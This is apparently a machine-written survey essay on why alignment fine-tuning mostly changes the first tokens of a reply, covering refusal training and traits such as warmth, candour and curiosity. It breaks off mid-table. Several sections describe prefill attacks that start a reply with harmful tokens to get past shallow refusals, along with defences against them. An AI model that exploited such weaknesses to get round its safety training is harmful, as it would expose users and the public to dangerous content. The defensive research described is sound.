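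*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that base and tuned models disagree more often when the base model is less confident. On school mathematics problems, when the base Llama-2-70B gave its top choice of token a probability below 10%, the tuned version chose a different one more than 90% of the time. Base models grow more confident as text accumulates, so some of the fall in disagreement would probably appear whatever the tuning had taught. None of these studies measures how much of the fall this explains.

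### Letting the base model write

The confound is weaker when the base model writes most of the answer. In Fei and colleagues' method, a large base model writes until the probability of its top choice for the next word falls below a threshold. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. About 10% of the final tokens come from the small model, and most of these are formatting or connecting words.

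On 11 standard tests, the base Llama-2-70B averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% with help from the tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The tuned 70-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7%, and the tuned 7-billion-parameter model alone averaged 42.5%. For Gemma-2-27B, the method reached 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for the tuned model. The method also roughly matched the tuned models on open-ended requests. URIAL did slightly better on those requests for two of the three model families, but much worse on the standard tests.

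This result supports the superficial alignment hypothesis more strongly than the replayed answers do, because the base model was not simply following a finished text. But the small model could supply words throughout the answer. In one example, its words include "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" later, where the answer turns to step-by-step working. The result shows that tuned behaviour may need few tokens, but not that the early ones are enough.

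Yang and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Llama-3 models and found that most of the help came early in the reply. A few stylistic words were enough to bring the base model's branching factor down to the range typical of tuned models. This is the best evidence in these studies that much of tuning's effect on ordinary answers comes through the opening. But the branching factor measures only how many continuations are plausible, so a brusque model and a kind one could have the same value. To test a trait such as warmth, one would stop the help after the first sentence and have judges score the warmth of the later sentences.

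### What counts as superficial?

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that tuning also improves abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number grew.

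They trained one Llama-3-8B model on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer a pleasant, conversational answer even when it is wrong. This weakens any argument for the hypothesis that relies on overall preferences, as much of LIMA's does. The result also suggests that style is quick to learn, although the "format" learned from 100 examples was a fixed way of laying out sub-questions, which is much simpler than a trait.

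Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of tuning from the rest. A language model turns text into internal states through many layers, and a final layer converts the last state into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept all the earlier layers of a base model fixed and trained only a change to the final one, so that its predictions imitated those of the tuned model. They counted whatever this change could capture as superficial.

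For Llama-2 models, the new final layer reproduced all of the improvement on tests of harmful and toxic replies, but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of that in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge is a large part of alignment but "not the whole story". The results by position are more relevant to token depth. The tuned and base models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and the new layer removed nearly all of that difference. Later differences were smaller, but the new layer captured less of them. What tuning changes late in a reply may therefore depend more on how the model processes the preceding text, which a curve of divergence against position would not show. None of the tests measured a trait, so they don't show how much of a change in warmth the new layer would reproduce.

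Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to identify "superficial" with what a final layer can learn. They propose a measure based on the length of computer programs instead. Let T be a task, δ a target score, and θ the weights of a pretrained model. The complexity of the task given the model is

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

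The program may contain a prompt, training data, or extra weights, all of which count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one given a pretrained model.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems. None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. Because the definition includes a target score, it also answers part of Raghavendra and colleagues' objection: a short program may reach a good score even if the best possible score requires far more information. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the measured lengths are upper limits.

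Defined this way, the hypothesis has no bearing on token depth. An instruction to be warm in every sentence takes only a few dozen bytes, but a model that follows it will write differently from beginning to end. A trait could therefore be superficial, in the sense that it takes very little information to bring out, and still affect the whole reply.

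## Why does refusal training act mostly on the first tokens?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 offer explanations for why refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens, even though its objectives cover every token in a reply. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that there is no training signal beyond the point where the text so far determines how harmful the reply will be. Lyu and colleagues argue that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to correct in later tokens. Both explanations could be true, since Young analyses training against a harm score on replies that the model writes itself, while Lyu and colleagues analyse imitation and DPO on a fixed set of replies.

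### How much each token reveals about harm

Young starts with a single prompt and a function that gives every complete reply a harm score from 0 to 1. Partway through a reply the final score is still uncertain, but we can average it over all the ways the model might finish:

hₜ = E[ Harm | first t tokens ]

Before the first token, h₀ is the model's average harm on this prompt. After the last token, h equals the actual score. Each token in between moves the estimate by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. These changes average to zero given the text so far, because hₜ₋₁ already takes into account every token that might come next. The final score is the starting estimate plus all the changes:

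Harm = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The harm information at position t is the mean square of the change there:

Iₜ = E[ Δₜ² ]

To get the variance of the harm score, we square the sum of the changes and take the average. The products of two different changes drop out. By the time the later change happens, the earlier one is a known number, and the later one still averages to zero. Only the squares remain, so

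Var(Harm) = I₁ + I₂ + … + I_T

Dividing Iₜ by this total gives the share of the variation in harm that the token at position t accounts for.

Suppose a model opens 30% of its replies to a request with "Sure" and the rest with "Sorry", and that every "Sure" reply is harmful and no "Sorry" reply is. Then h₀ is 0.3. The first token raises the estimate by 0.7 with probability 0.3, or lowers it by 0.3 with probability 0.7, so I₁ = 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A score that is 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.21. The first token therefore accounts for all the variance in the score, however much the wording of later tokens varies.

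### From harm information to the training signal

Training uses a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise average harm fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Young shows that the gradient of average harm is a sum with one term per position:

Gₜ = E[ Cov( hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ]

The second item in the covariance is the change in weights that would make token yₜ more likely. The covariance is over the possible next tokens, and E averages over the texts the model might have written up to that point. A position therefore contributes only if the choice of token there affects expected harm.

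We can check this in the example by treating the log-odds of "Sure" as an adjustable number, z. When "Sure" has probability 0.3, the derivative of the log probability with respect to z is 0.7 for "Sure" and −0.3 for "Sorry". Expected harm is 1 after "Sure" and 0 after "Sorry", so the covariance between expected harm and the derivative is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21. Lowering z therefore reduces expected harm. At the second token, expected harm is the same whichever word comes next, so the covariance is zero, and more training of the same kind wouldn't change that.

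Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of tokens that determines the score. In the example, it is one token. Beyond the horizon, harm information and the gradient of average harm are exactly zero.

When the early tokens leave some doubt about the score, later positions can still receive a signal, but there is a limit on its size. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which leads to

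‖Gₜ‖ ≤ √(F × Iₜ)

where F is an upper limit on how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights. A position with a hundredth of the harm information has a ceiling one tenth as high.

The last step concerns where training ends up. Young considers a model that minimises

λ × E[Harm] + D(P ‖ P_base)

so it tries to reduce harm while staying close to the base model, and λ sets how much harm counts. When λ is small, the weights move by an amount proportional to λ times the gradient. Divergence near the base model grows with the square of that movement, so at equilibrium the divergence at position t is at most of order λ²Iₜ. This version of the argument assumes that each position has its own parameters.

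Young concludes that divergence tracks harm information, but the bounds imply only that a position with almost no harm information should change very little. A position with a lot of it may also change little, for example if the gradients from different texts cancel out.

The small-λ assumption is also unrealistic for refusal training. We can solve the example exactly, because the best distribution multiplies each reply's base probability by e to the power of −λ × Harm, then rescales. At λ = 0.1, "Sure" falls from 30% to 27.9%, and the divergence is 0.0010, close to the approximation ½λ²I₁. At λ = 5, "Sure" falls to 0.3%, which is more like a working refusal model, but the divergence is 0.34 while the approximation gives 2.6. The conclusion about later tokens doesn't depend on λ in this example, because every continuation of "Sure" has the same harm score and so the same multiplier.

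The harm score is also an idealisation, because developers usually have to estimate harm with a reward model trained on limited data. Young notes that such a model may have its own harm horizon. If its score depends mainly on whether the response opens with an apology, training could be shallow even where the real harm depends on what follows.

### Is the harm fixed, or does training rarely get that far?

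In real models, a compliant opening doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. Tuned Llama produced a fully harmful reply only 42.1% of the time after five harmful tokens. To make the example more realistic, we can suppose that at the tenth token of a "Sure" reply, the model continues into harmful detail two thirds of the time and backs out otherwise. "Sorry" replies remain harmless.

| | First token | Tenth token | Total |
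|---|---|---|---|
| Harm information | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.160 |
| Share of the variance | 58% | 42% | 100% |

The tenth token now matters a great deal, and the optimal solution to Young's objective would change it. At λ = 5, the chance of continuing into harmful detail after "Sure" would fall from 67% to 1.3%. Shallow alignment is therefore optimal only if the opening determines whether the response is harmful. Otherwise, a perfectly trained model would also learn to recover after an opening like "Sure".

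Qi and colleagues had earlier given an informal reason why actual training doesn't produce that model. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on replies the model writes itself. Once it nearly always starts with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one. Imitation data has a similar gap, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help with a harmful request and then refuse.

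In the example, if reinforcement learning cuts "Sure" from 30% to 1% of replies before the model has learned to back out, harm information at the tenth token falls from 0.067 to 0.002. The choice at that token matters as much as before when the model reaches it, but the model reaches it one thirtieth as often. Harm information is an average over the model's own replies, so it can be low either because the outcome is already certain or because the model rarely reaches a point where the outcome is uncertain.

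Recovery training by Qi and colleagues cut tuned Llama's rate of harmful replies after five harmful tokens to 2.8%. Later tokens could therefore still change the outcome, and ordinary training had given the model too little practice with them. This favours their explanation over a strict harm horizon, at least for that model.

Young proposes a similar remedy, which penalizes the model for failing to produce recovery tokens such as "Sorry" after harmful text from an outside source. Beyond the harm horizon, the penalty would ideally add μγᵗ⁻¹ to the log-odds of recovery at position t, where μ is the strength of the penalty and γ, at most 1, lets it fade with position. Adding 5 to the log-odds would raise a 1% chance of recovery to about 60%, but a one-in-a-million chance to only about 0.015%. Recovery may therefore be hard to train where the base model almost never recovers.

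Young argues that deep alignment needs a different objective rather than more data. But Qi and colleagues made alignment at least somewhat deeper using ordinary imitation on different examples, so Young's claim holds only if "more data" means more of the usual kind.

### A base model can already finish a refusal

Lyu and colleagues base their explanation on autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. They formally define a base model as having this property on a set of texts if, for any small ε, there is a position after which it gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They assume the property holds for both the refusals and the harmful replies in safety training data.

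Imitation training pushes up the score the model gives to the correct next token with strength 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. If the base model gives "Sorry" a 5% chance at the start of a reply, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word of the refusal a 99% chance, the push is only 0.01. The later words are still part of the objective, but the model already predicts them well.

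Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At late positions, the derivative of the token probabilities with respect to the weights is at most C√(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. A training step therefore changes late predictions only slightly. They remain almost as confident, so the next step also changes them only slightly. After a fixed number of steps, the late predictions are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

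The theorem assumes that the step size is small enough to limit how far the weights move over all of training, and that training succeeds on the first tokens. It shows that late positions can stay close to the base model under these conditions, but not that a full training run will meet them.

The near-certainty assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at about 0.5. They consider this high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, but call the result a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption, not a literal verification.

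The proof relies on near-certainty, and a probability of 0.5 is too low for it to work. With ε = 0.5, the bound √(2ε) equals 1, but the quantity it is supposed to limit is below 1 for any set of probabilities, so the bound rules nothing out. Many smaller pushes can also add up to more than one large push. If one opening token has a probability of 1% and each of 100 later tokens has a probability of 50%, the sizes of the later pushes total 50, compared with 0.99 at the opening.

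For imitation, though, we can assume less and reach much the same conclusion. Training on later tokens will do little if the base model's probabilities match the token frequencies in the training data, even when no single word is certain. Suppose half the refusals that begin "I cannot" continue with "fulfill" and half with "help", and the base model gives each word a 50% chance. The two sets of examples push the words' scores in opposite directions, and on average the pushes cancel. More generally, the average push on a token's score is the token's frequency in the training data at that point minus the probability the model gives it. We can't tell how closely the two match from an average next-token probability of 0.5.

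DPO is a harder case, because it also pushes down the tokens of the rejected harmful reply. As a token's probability falls, 1 − p grows, so DPO pushes it down harder. However, DPO also reduces the weight of a pair once the model clearly favours the preferred reply. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, standard DPO made the tokens of unsafe replies much less likely well past the opening. Their starting models weren't ordinary base models, but the result is evidence against applying the theorem to full DPO training runs.

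Autoregressive consistency also works against safety. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful.

### Do later tokens get weaker gradients in general?

A third explanation is that the problem is a general feature of training models to predict one token at a time. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; the published version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*) gives two reasons to expect gradients to be concentrated early. First, later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their signal. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the objective.

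Neither reason is enough to explain shallow refusals. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, every position passes through the same number of layers, and a late token can draw directly on any earlier one. A longer context therefore doesn't mean a longer chain of computation, as it would in a network that reads one word at a time. The second reason is sounder, but parameters are shared across positions, so gradients from early tokens can also change late predictions.

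Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, which would be the natural test of their explanation, but they don't report its values. They do report that after training, Llama-3.1-8B's divergence from the base model was about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. This agrees with the earlier refusal curves, but the other two explanations also predict a decline.

They also tried to correct the problem during generation by penalising tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did. The success rate of attacks that prefilled four harmful tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This is good evidence that the remaining base-model preferences contribute to the failures, but it doesn't show that weak gradients are the reason those preferences remain.

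If gradients weakened at later tokens whatever the training was for, most kinds of training should be shallow, including training for traits. Other results suggest that the training signal matters more. Reasoning training leaves differences that persist hundreds of tokens into a response. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compared several reinforcement learning methods for reasoning. GRPO, a widely used method, and RLSD left most positions close to the base model, while the paper's own method, RLRT, changed far more of them. The comparison counts changed positions but doesn't include their locations. Still, it shows that training on sequences of tokens doesn't produce one fixed pattern of change.

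*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a related way that learning can stall early. Stock refusals are easy to predict from simple cues in a prompt, such as the word "exploit". Once the model relies on these cues, its errors shrink, which weakens the signal that would teach it to recognise harmful intent. The paper calls this "gradient starvation". Because it affects which parts of the prompt the model learns to use, it could make refusals superficial even if training changed many tokens of the reply.

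### What the experiments can tell us so far

Young's paper contains no experiments, but harm information is measurable in principle. It is the average amount by which the next token reduces the remaining variance of the harm score. A researcher could cut replies off at each position, sample many endings, score them, and find where the variance falls.

Ri and colleagues did something close to this when they cut off models' reasoning and sampled final answers. Their disagreement measure, 4q(1 − q), is four times the variance in whether the model refuses. After a fifth of the reasoning, the measure averaged below 0.2, so the remaining variance averaged below 0.05, compared with a maximum of 0.25. This fits the idea that early text largely decides the outcome, although they measured refusal rather than harm.

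Direct measurements of gradients come from training that removes refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful answers, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. We would expect this because a model that almost always begins with a refusal has to learn to begin with "Sure". The result doesn't show that gradients had the same pattern when the model first learned to refuse.

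Even this kind of training changes tokens beyond the opening. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) excluded the first five tokens of every reply from fine-tuning, and the model was safer than one trained on all tokens. But some later tokens, including the seventh, also moved strongly towards the less safe model, and the paper concludes that excluding a fixed number of opening tokens isn't enough.

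The opening of a response has unusual influence in at least some reasoning models. *First Token Matters* (2026) found a sharp safety-related drop at the first generated token of an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding a specially trained token at the start of the response prevented the drop. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's prompt gave much less protection. These results show that the start of a response is an effective place to intervene, but they don't show how the original safety training was distributed.

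Young assumes separate parameters for each position, but real models use the same weights at every position, so a change that makes the first token safer can also alter the fortieth. Young shows that with shared weights, divergence beyond the harm horizon can be above zero but is unrelated to harm. The late divergence of 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured is consistent with this result, though it could equally come from useful training at those positions.

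Young also predicts that after harmful text, an aligned model should be about as likely as its base model to produce recovery tokens. The proof doesn't establish this, because expected harm beyond the horizon is constant by definition and so doesn't correlate with any change in token probabilities, even a large increase in the chance of "Sorry". Shared weights could therefore spread some ability to recover to late positions by accident. Researchers could test this by starting a base model and its aligned version with the same harmful text and comparing how often each one recovers.

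## Should warmth, candour and curiosity be expected to be as shallow?

Warmth, candour and curiosity need not be as shallow as refusals. In Young's explanation, training acts at the tokens that determine a reply's harm score, and the mathematics applies equally to a score that measures a trait. How shallow each trait is then depends on how much the opening determines how warm, candid or curious the rest of the reply will be. This is an inference from the theory, because Young covers only harm. The closest measurements come from datasets that mark one of two replies as better.

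### Trait information

Let S be a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly a complete reply shows a trait. The trait information at position t is

Iₜ = E[ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)² ]

where sₜ is the expected score after the first t tokens. As with harm, these terms add up to the variance of the score, and training pushes only on positions where the choice of token changes the expected score. For a longer passage, we can add up the information of its tokens.

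Suppose a reply has ten passages, each equally likely to be warm or plain, independently of the others. The score is the share of passages that are warm. Learning whether a passage is warm moves the expected score up or down by 0.05, so each passage contributes 0.0025 to a total variance of 0.025. The opening passage therefore accounts for 10% of the variance in the trait score, the same as any other.

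Training would then act on the whole reply. Suppose training maximises λ × E[S] minus the divergence from the earlier model, where λ is the weight given to the trait. At λ = 10, the chance of warmth rises from 50% to 73% in every passage, and each passage diverges from the earlier model by the same amount.

### When the opening sets the tone

Real passages aren't independent, because a model tends to continue in the style of its earlier text. Suppose, for example, that the opening is equally likely to be warm or plain, and nine passages follow. Each of the nine is warm with probability 0.8 after a warm opening and 0.2 after a plain one. The score is the share of the nine that are warm, so the opening affects the score only by influencing them.

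The opening moves the expected score from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, which gives it trait information of 0.3² = 0.09. The nine later passages together add 0.16 / 9, or about 0.018. The opening therefore accounts for 83.5% of the total of about 0.108. A reader would find warmth throughout these replies, even though most of the variation comes from the choice of opening.

With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the opening contributes 0.0025 to a total of 0.03, or about 8%, and each later passage contributes slightly more. A trait that shows throughout a reply may therefore have been trained mostly at the start or throughout, and reading the finished replies would not tell us which.

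The opening's share of the variance also depends on the reply's length. With 99 later passages, the opening would account for half of the variance even with the weak link of 0.55 and 0.45, because the passages' independent variation averages out while the opening's influence does not. But this assumes the opening affects the last passage as much as the second. If each passage instead has an 80% chance of matching the one before it, the opening's influence fades through the reply. With nine later passages, the opening then carries about 8% of the trait information, and no later passage carries more than 14%.

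We don't know whether the greeting in a real reply sets the tone for the whole reply, or whether each sentence takes its tone mainly from the one before it.

### A warm opening leaves more to improve

Another difference is that once a reply has begun with a refusal, its expected harm is usually close to zero, so training can gain little by changing the rest. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a fifth of the later passages are still plain after a warm opening, so training that rewards warmth can keep improving them even once warm openings are nearly certain.

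Solving the training objective exactly, as for refusals, gives:

| Weight on the trait (λ) | Warm opening | Later passage warm, after a warm opening | Share of divergence at the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 87% | 73% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 36% |

Light training mostly changes the opening of a response, as the location of the trait information would suggest. With heavy training, the opening can improve little further, and nearly two thirds of the divergence is in the later passages. So even a trait that depends strongly on the opening may become less shallow as training continues.

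After a plain opening, the ideal solution at λ = 20 would raise the chance of warmth in each later passage from 20% to 70%. Reinforcement learning might never achieve this recovery, because a model that almost always opens warmly gets little practice at continuing from a plain opening. It could learn to be warmer throughout its own replies and still stay cold after a plain opening that someone else wrote.

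### How much does an opening reveal in practice?

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured something close to trait information. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired replies in which GPT-4's ratings mark one as better. They trained a separate reward model for each of four qualities, then repeated the training with only the first part of every reply. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the better reply. Guessing would give 50%.

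| Quality | Whole reply | First 50% | First 30% | First 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89% | 90% | 87% | 73% |
| Honesty | 87% | 88% | 84% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 91% | 91% | 87% | 69% |
| Truthfulness | 85% | 84% | 83% | 64% |

The first half of a reply was as informative as the whole, and the first tenth was well above chance. This supports the idea that early text largely determines how an AI judge rates a reply. But the first tenth lacked much of the information in the full reply, and in a 300-token reply it would be 30 tokens, far longer than a stock refusal opening.

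The result may overstate how much the opening would matter in trait training. Replies in a preference dataset can come from different writers, and the opening may reveal which writer is generally better. Trait information concerns differences among one model's replies to the same prompt, where the opening may reveal less. But the early signal also appears in human replies, so it isn't just a by-product of how language models write. When a reward model was trained on only the first quarter of each reply in a human-written dataset, its accuracy on a standard test fell from 70.1% to 67.1%.

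Safety comparisons weren't consistently easier to judge from the start of a reply than chat comparisons. With one dataset, training on only the first quarter of each reply lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 80.3% on safety and from 80.7% to 59.8% on chat. With UltraFeedback, accuracy fell further on safety than on chat.

Qi, Qiu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on truncated replies. Its length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before training. It rose to 24.9% after training on whole replies and to 25.2% after training on the first halves, but was 21.1% after training on the first quarters. A reward model trained on the first quarters of the same dataset still reached 69.9% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for whole replies. The first quarter of a reply can evidently be enough to judge it fairly well, even when DPO on that quarter doesn't improve the model.

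In a separate comparison, a DPO-trained Llama 3 model differed most from its predecessor in the early tokens, and the difference then shrank. This shows that an early peak isn't limited to refusals. However, the predecessor may have been following the style of the text so far, so a small difference later doesn't rule out a lasting tendency.

### Warmth

Warmth is probably the trait most like refusal, because much of it appears in opening greetings and expressions of sympathy. A friendly start also gives the model a tone to continue. But warmth can appear later in a reply too, such as in gentler wording partway through advice or in a reassuring close.

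Annotated replies suggest that later parts of a reply also matter for warmth. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had three models reply to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Human annotators marked each phrase by its function, such as paraphrasing the person's situation, validating their feelings or giving advice. A single template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies and covered 85% to 92% of the text in those replies. The template begins with paraphrase and validation, sometimes after an expression of sympathy. Advice and information follow, with further validation or encouragement in between.

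One reply to a person struggling with rage over a video game opens with sympathy, lists six strategies, and ends by saying that it's okay to step back. This template also fitted 60% to 83% of three newer models' replies to 1,000 posts, based on an AI classifier's annotations. Warmth in these replies therefore returns after long stretches of practical text and isn't confined to the greeting.

That doesn't show that training acts there. If every reply ended with the same reassurance, the ending would have zero trait information because it would add nothing to the variation in warmth. The study also didn't compare the models with earlier versions, so it can't show which phrases their training added. Lin and colleagues did compare tuned models with base models, and found that tuning shifted tokens including "glad" and the start of closing reminders.

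Warmth would plausibly produce a high peak in divergence at the greeting, smaller peaks where later sentences begin, and another near the close. Word choices in between, such as "unfortunately" instead of a blunter phrase, could add small differences. How much the greeting contributes should depend on whether it constrains the rest of the reply. "I'm sorry to hear that" could lead equally well to a thoughtful reply or to a list that ignores the person.

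### Candour

A candid reply has to deliver an unwelcome judgement, but the model can often put that off until well after the opening. Suppose someone asks for feedback on a weak business plan. The model opens with praise in nine replies out of ten, whether or not it later mentions the main flaw. Around the sixtieth token, it is equally likely to raise the flaw or move on. If a reply scores 1 for raising the flaw and 0 otherwise, the choice near token 60 determines the score, and the opening doesn't help predict it.

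Training for candour would then change a token deep in the reply but few of the others, so the change would be neither shallow nor spread out.

*LLM-as-a-tutor in EFL Writing Education* (2023), a study of AI feedback for learners of English, notes that teachers often put praise before criticism or soften the criticism with words such as "could". In its example of an essay scored 2 out of 5, feedback from a standard prompt emphasised only the good points, while feedback from a prompt based on scores brought out more of the faults. So a model may be able to criticise an essay but not do so unless the prompt leads it to.

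How early candour appears in a reply depends on the question. If the user asks "Is my plan ready?", a reply that begins with "No" gives the judgement in its first word, so candour could be as shallow there as refusal. Young analyses one prompt at a time and gives no rule for combining the profiles of different prompts, so candour may not have a single depth.

The preference data count somewhat against a late peak. Of the four qualities that Qi, Qiu and colleagues tested, honesty was the easiest to judge from the first tenth of a reply, at 76%. But an honesty rating isn't a measure of willingness to give bad news, and many prompts give a model no bad news to deliver. A proper test would use only prompts that call for an unwelcome judgement.

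### Curiosity

Curiosity most often appears as a question or an aside. When a reply ends with a question, the model could have stopped just before it, so the important choice may be between the end-of-reply token and a word such as "What". If half of a model's replies end with a question, the score counts only those questions, and nothing earlier in a reply predicts them, then all the information about the trait is at this choice, and we would expect the clearest change at the end of the reply.

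Such questions seem to be rare. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, only 0.9% to 10.9% of replies, depending on the model, included a question meant to understand the person better, although the instructions set a 150-word limit. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an interview chatbot. Acknowledgements and restatements made up 34.1% of its turns, and questions that probed an answer more deeply made up only 4.9%.

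These probes were 9.1% of the turns that contained any question, which implies that more than half of the bot's turns asked something. Counting question marks would therefore greatly overstate its curiosity. A measure of curiosity has to distinguish questions that follow up on what the person said from questions that are simply next on a list.

Rarity also weakens the training signal. If 5% of replies end with a real question, the variance of the score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.25 if half of them do. Reinforcement learning can reward only the questions the model happens to ask, so it may start slowly. Imitation has an advantage because its examples can all end with a question, even if the model rarely asks one.

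A good question becomes useful in the next turn, when the user answers it, so raters who see only one reply may prefer one that simply gives an answer. *STaR-GATE* (2024), which trains models to ask clarifying questions, notes that standard preference methods optimise single replies, and cites evidence that RLHF is associated with fewer follow-up questions and less acknowledgement of the user. If the training score doesn't reward curiosity, the theory gives no reason to expect the trait at any depth.

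The position of asides is harder to predict, because a curious model might remark on an odd detail in the second sentence or the twentieth, and the opening need not determine which. Information about the trait would then be spread over many positions, with little at any one of them. An opening such as "What a fascinating problem!" could still make later asides more likely, so part of the trait may be shallow even if the questions are not.

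### Shared weights can spread a trait

A model uses the same weights at every position, and this matters more for traits than for refusals. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a weight that affects only the log-odds of a warm opening changes the expected score at a rate of 0.15 per unit, compared with 0.018 for a weight that affects only one later passage. But a weight that makes warm wording more likely in all nine later passages has a combined rate of 0.16, slightly more than the opening's.

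Small pushes in the same direction add up, so ordinary training steps could change the later passages a great deal even though the opening accounts for 83.5% of the variance. A penalty on divergence counteracts this, because changing nine passages incurs a larger penalty than changing one. With a strong penalty, the ideal solution again has about 83% of its divergence at the opening.

Training on the opening could also make later text warmer. If one internal feature favours warm wording everywhere, and training on the opening raises its effect by one unit of log-odds, the chance of warmth in a later passage could rise from 20% to 40%. For refusals, Young treats such incidental change as irrelevant to safety once the harm is settled. A trait may never be settled in this way, so added warmth in even the last sentence would still raise the score.

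But a model can also learn to behave differently at different positions. It always has access to how much of the reply it has written, and it could learn to be friendly in greetings without becoming friendlier elsewhere. We can't predict from the theory alone which of these a given round of training will produce.

### Imitation trains every token

Much character training uses example replies in which every token is a target, so its effect on later tokens depends on how far the examples differ from what the model already predicts. For example, a base model given a warm opening might be sympathetic in 60% of the sentences that follow. Training will change those sentences little if the examples are sympathetic in 65% of them, but will keep changing them if the examples are sympathetic in 95%.

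The two explanations of shallow refusals lead to different expectations for character. The argument by Lyu and colleagues relies on the base model's ability to finish a refusal. A base model may also be able to continue in a friendly tone, but it is less likely to produce the objections a particular candid persona would raise or the details that would interest a curious one. The more distinctive the character, the more the model should have to learn from imitation well after the opening of a response.

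There is some evidence for this difference between methods, though it comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* compared imitation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Imitation raised divergence across the whole response, and raised it further near the start. With reinforcement learning, average divergence was highest near the start, lower through the middle, and slightly higher again at the end, which the paper links to answer formatting and stopping. If character training works the same way, training on examples should spread a trait across more of the response than training on rewards does.

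### A low curve can hide most of the change

Suppose a trait-trained model diverges from its predecessor by 2 nats (units of divergence based on natural logarithms) at each of the first five tokens, and by 0.05 nats at each of the next 300. The first five tokens contribute 10 nats and the next 300 contribute 15, so 60% of the total divergence comes from tokens where a per-token plot would look almost flat.

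A divergence of 0.05 can be meaningful. In a choice between a warm phrase and a plain one, it corresponds to raising the chance of the warm phrase from 20% to about a third. It could also be the average of a few large changes, since a divergence of 2 nats at one token in every 40 averages 0.05. If these tokens come at different places in different replies, the average curve will look smooth. *Sparse but Critical* found that single responses in mathematics had scattered points of high divergence that did not show in the average curve.

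A large total doesn't show that the trait is there, either. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked at the tokens where two models' predictions differed most and found mainly low-level formatting. They found broader differences more often when they had a language model read the full replies. These included a conversational tone in one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and heavier use of tables in another.

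Checking only the most probable token can miss a trait. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) used two objectives to train models to imitate a teacher that had a description of the persona. The trained models matched the teacher's top token about equally often, but their writing differed. For an impersonal persona, models trained with one objective used 0.65 hedging expressions per 100 words, and those trained with the other used 0.51. For a thorough persona, the median reply was 1,114 words with one objective and 1,250 with the other. Small changes in the probabilities of less likely tokens can evidently change how a model writes over a whole reply.

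### Telling shallow, persistent and spread traits apart

Three simplified cases, in which a trait is shallow, spread or persistent, lead to different measurements. A shallow trait depends on the reply's opening, and training leaves later predictions unchanged. A spread trait comes from small changes to predictions throughout the reply, which don't depend much on its tone so far. With a persistent trait, training changes predictions little while the reply is in character, but it restores the trait when the text has departed from it.

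The table shows what we would expect when comparing a model from just before trait training with the trained one.

| Measurement | Shallow | Spread | Persistent |
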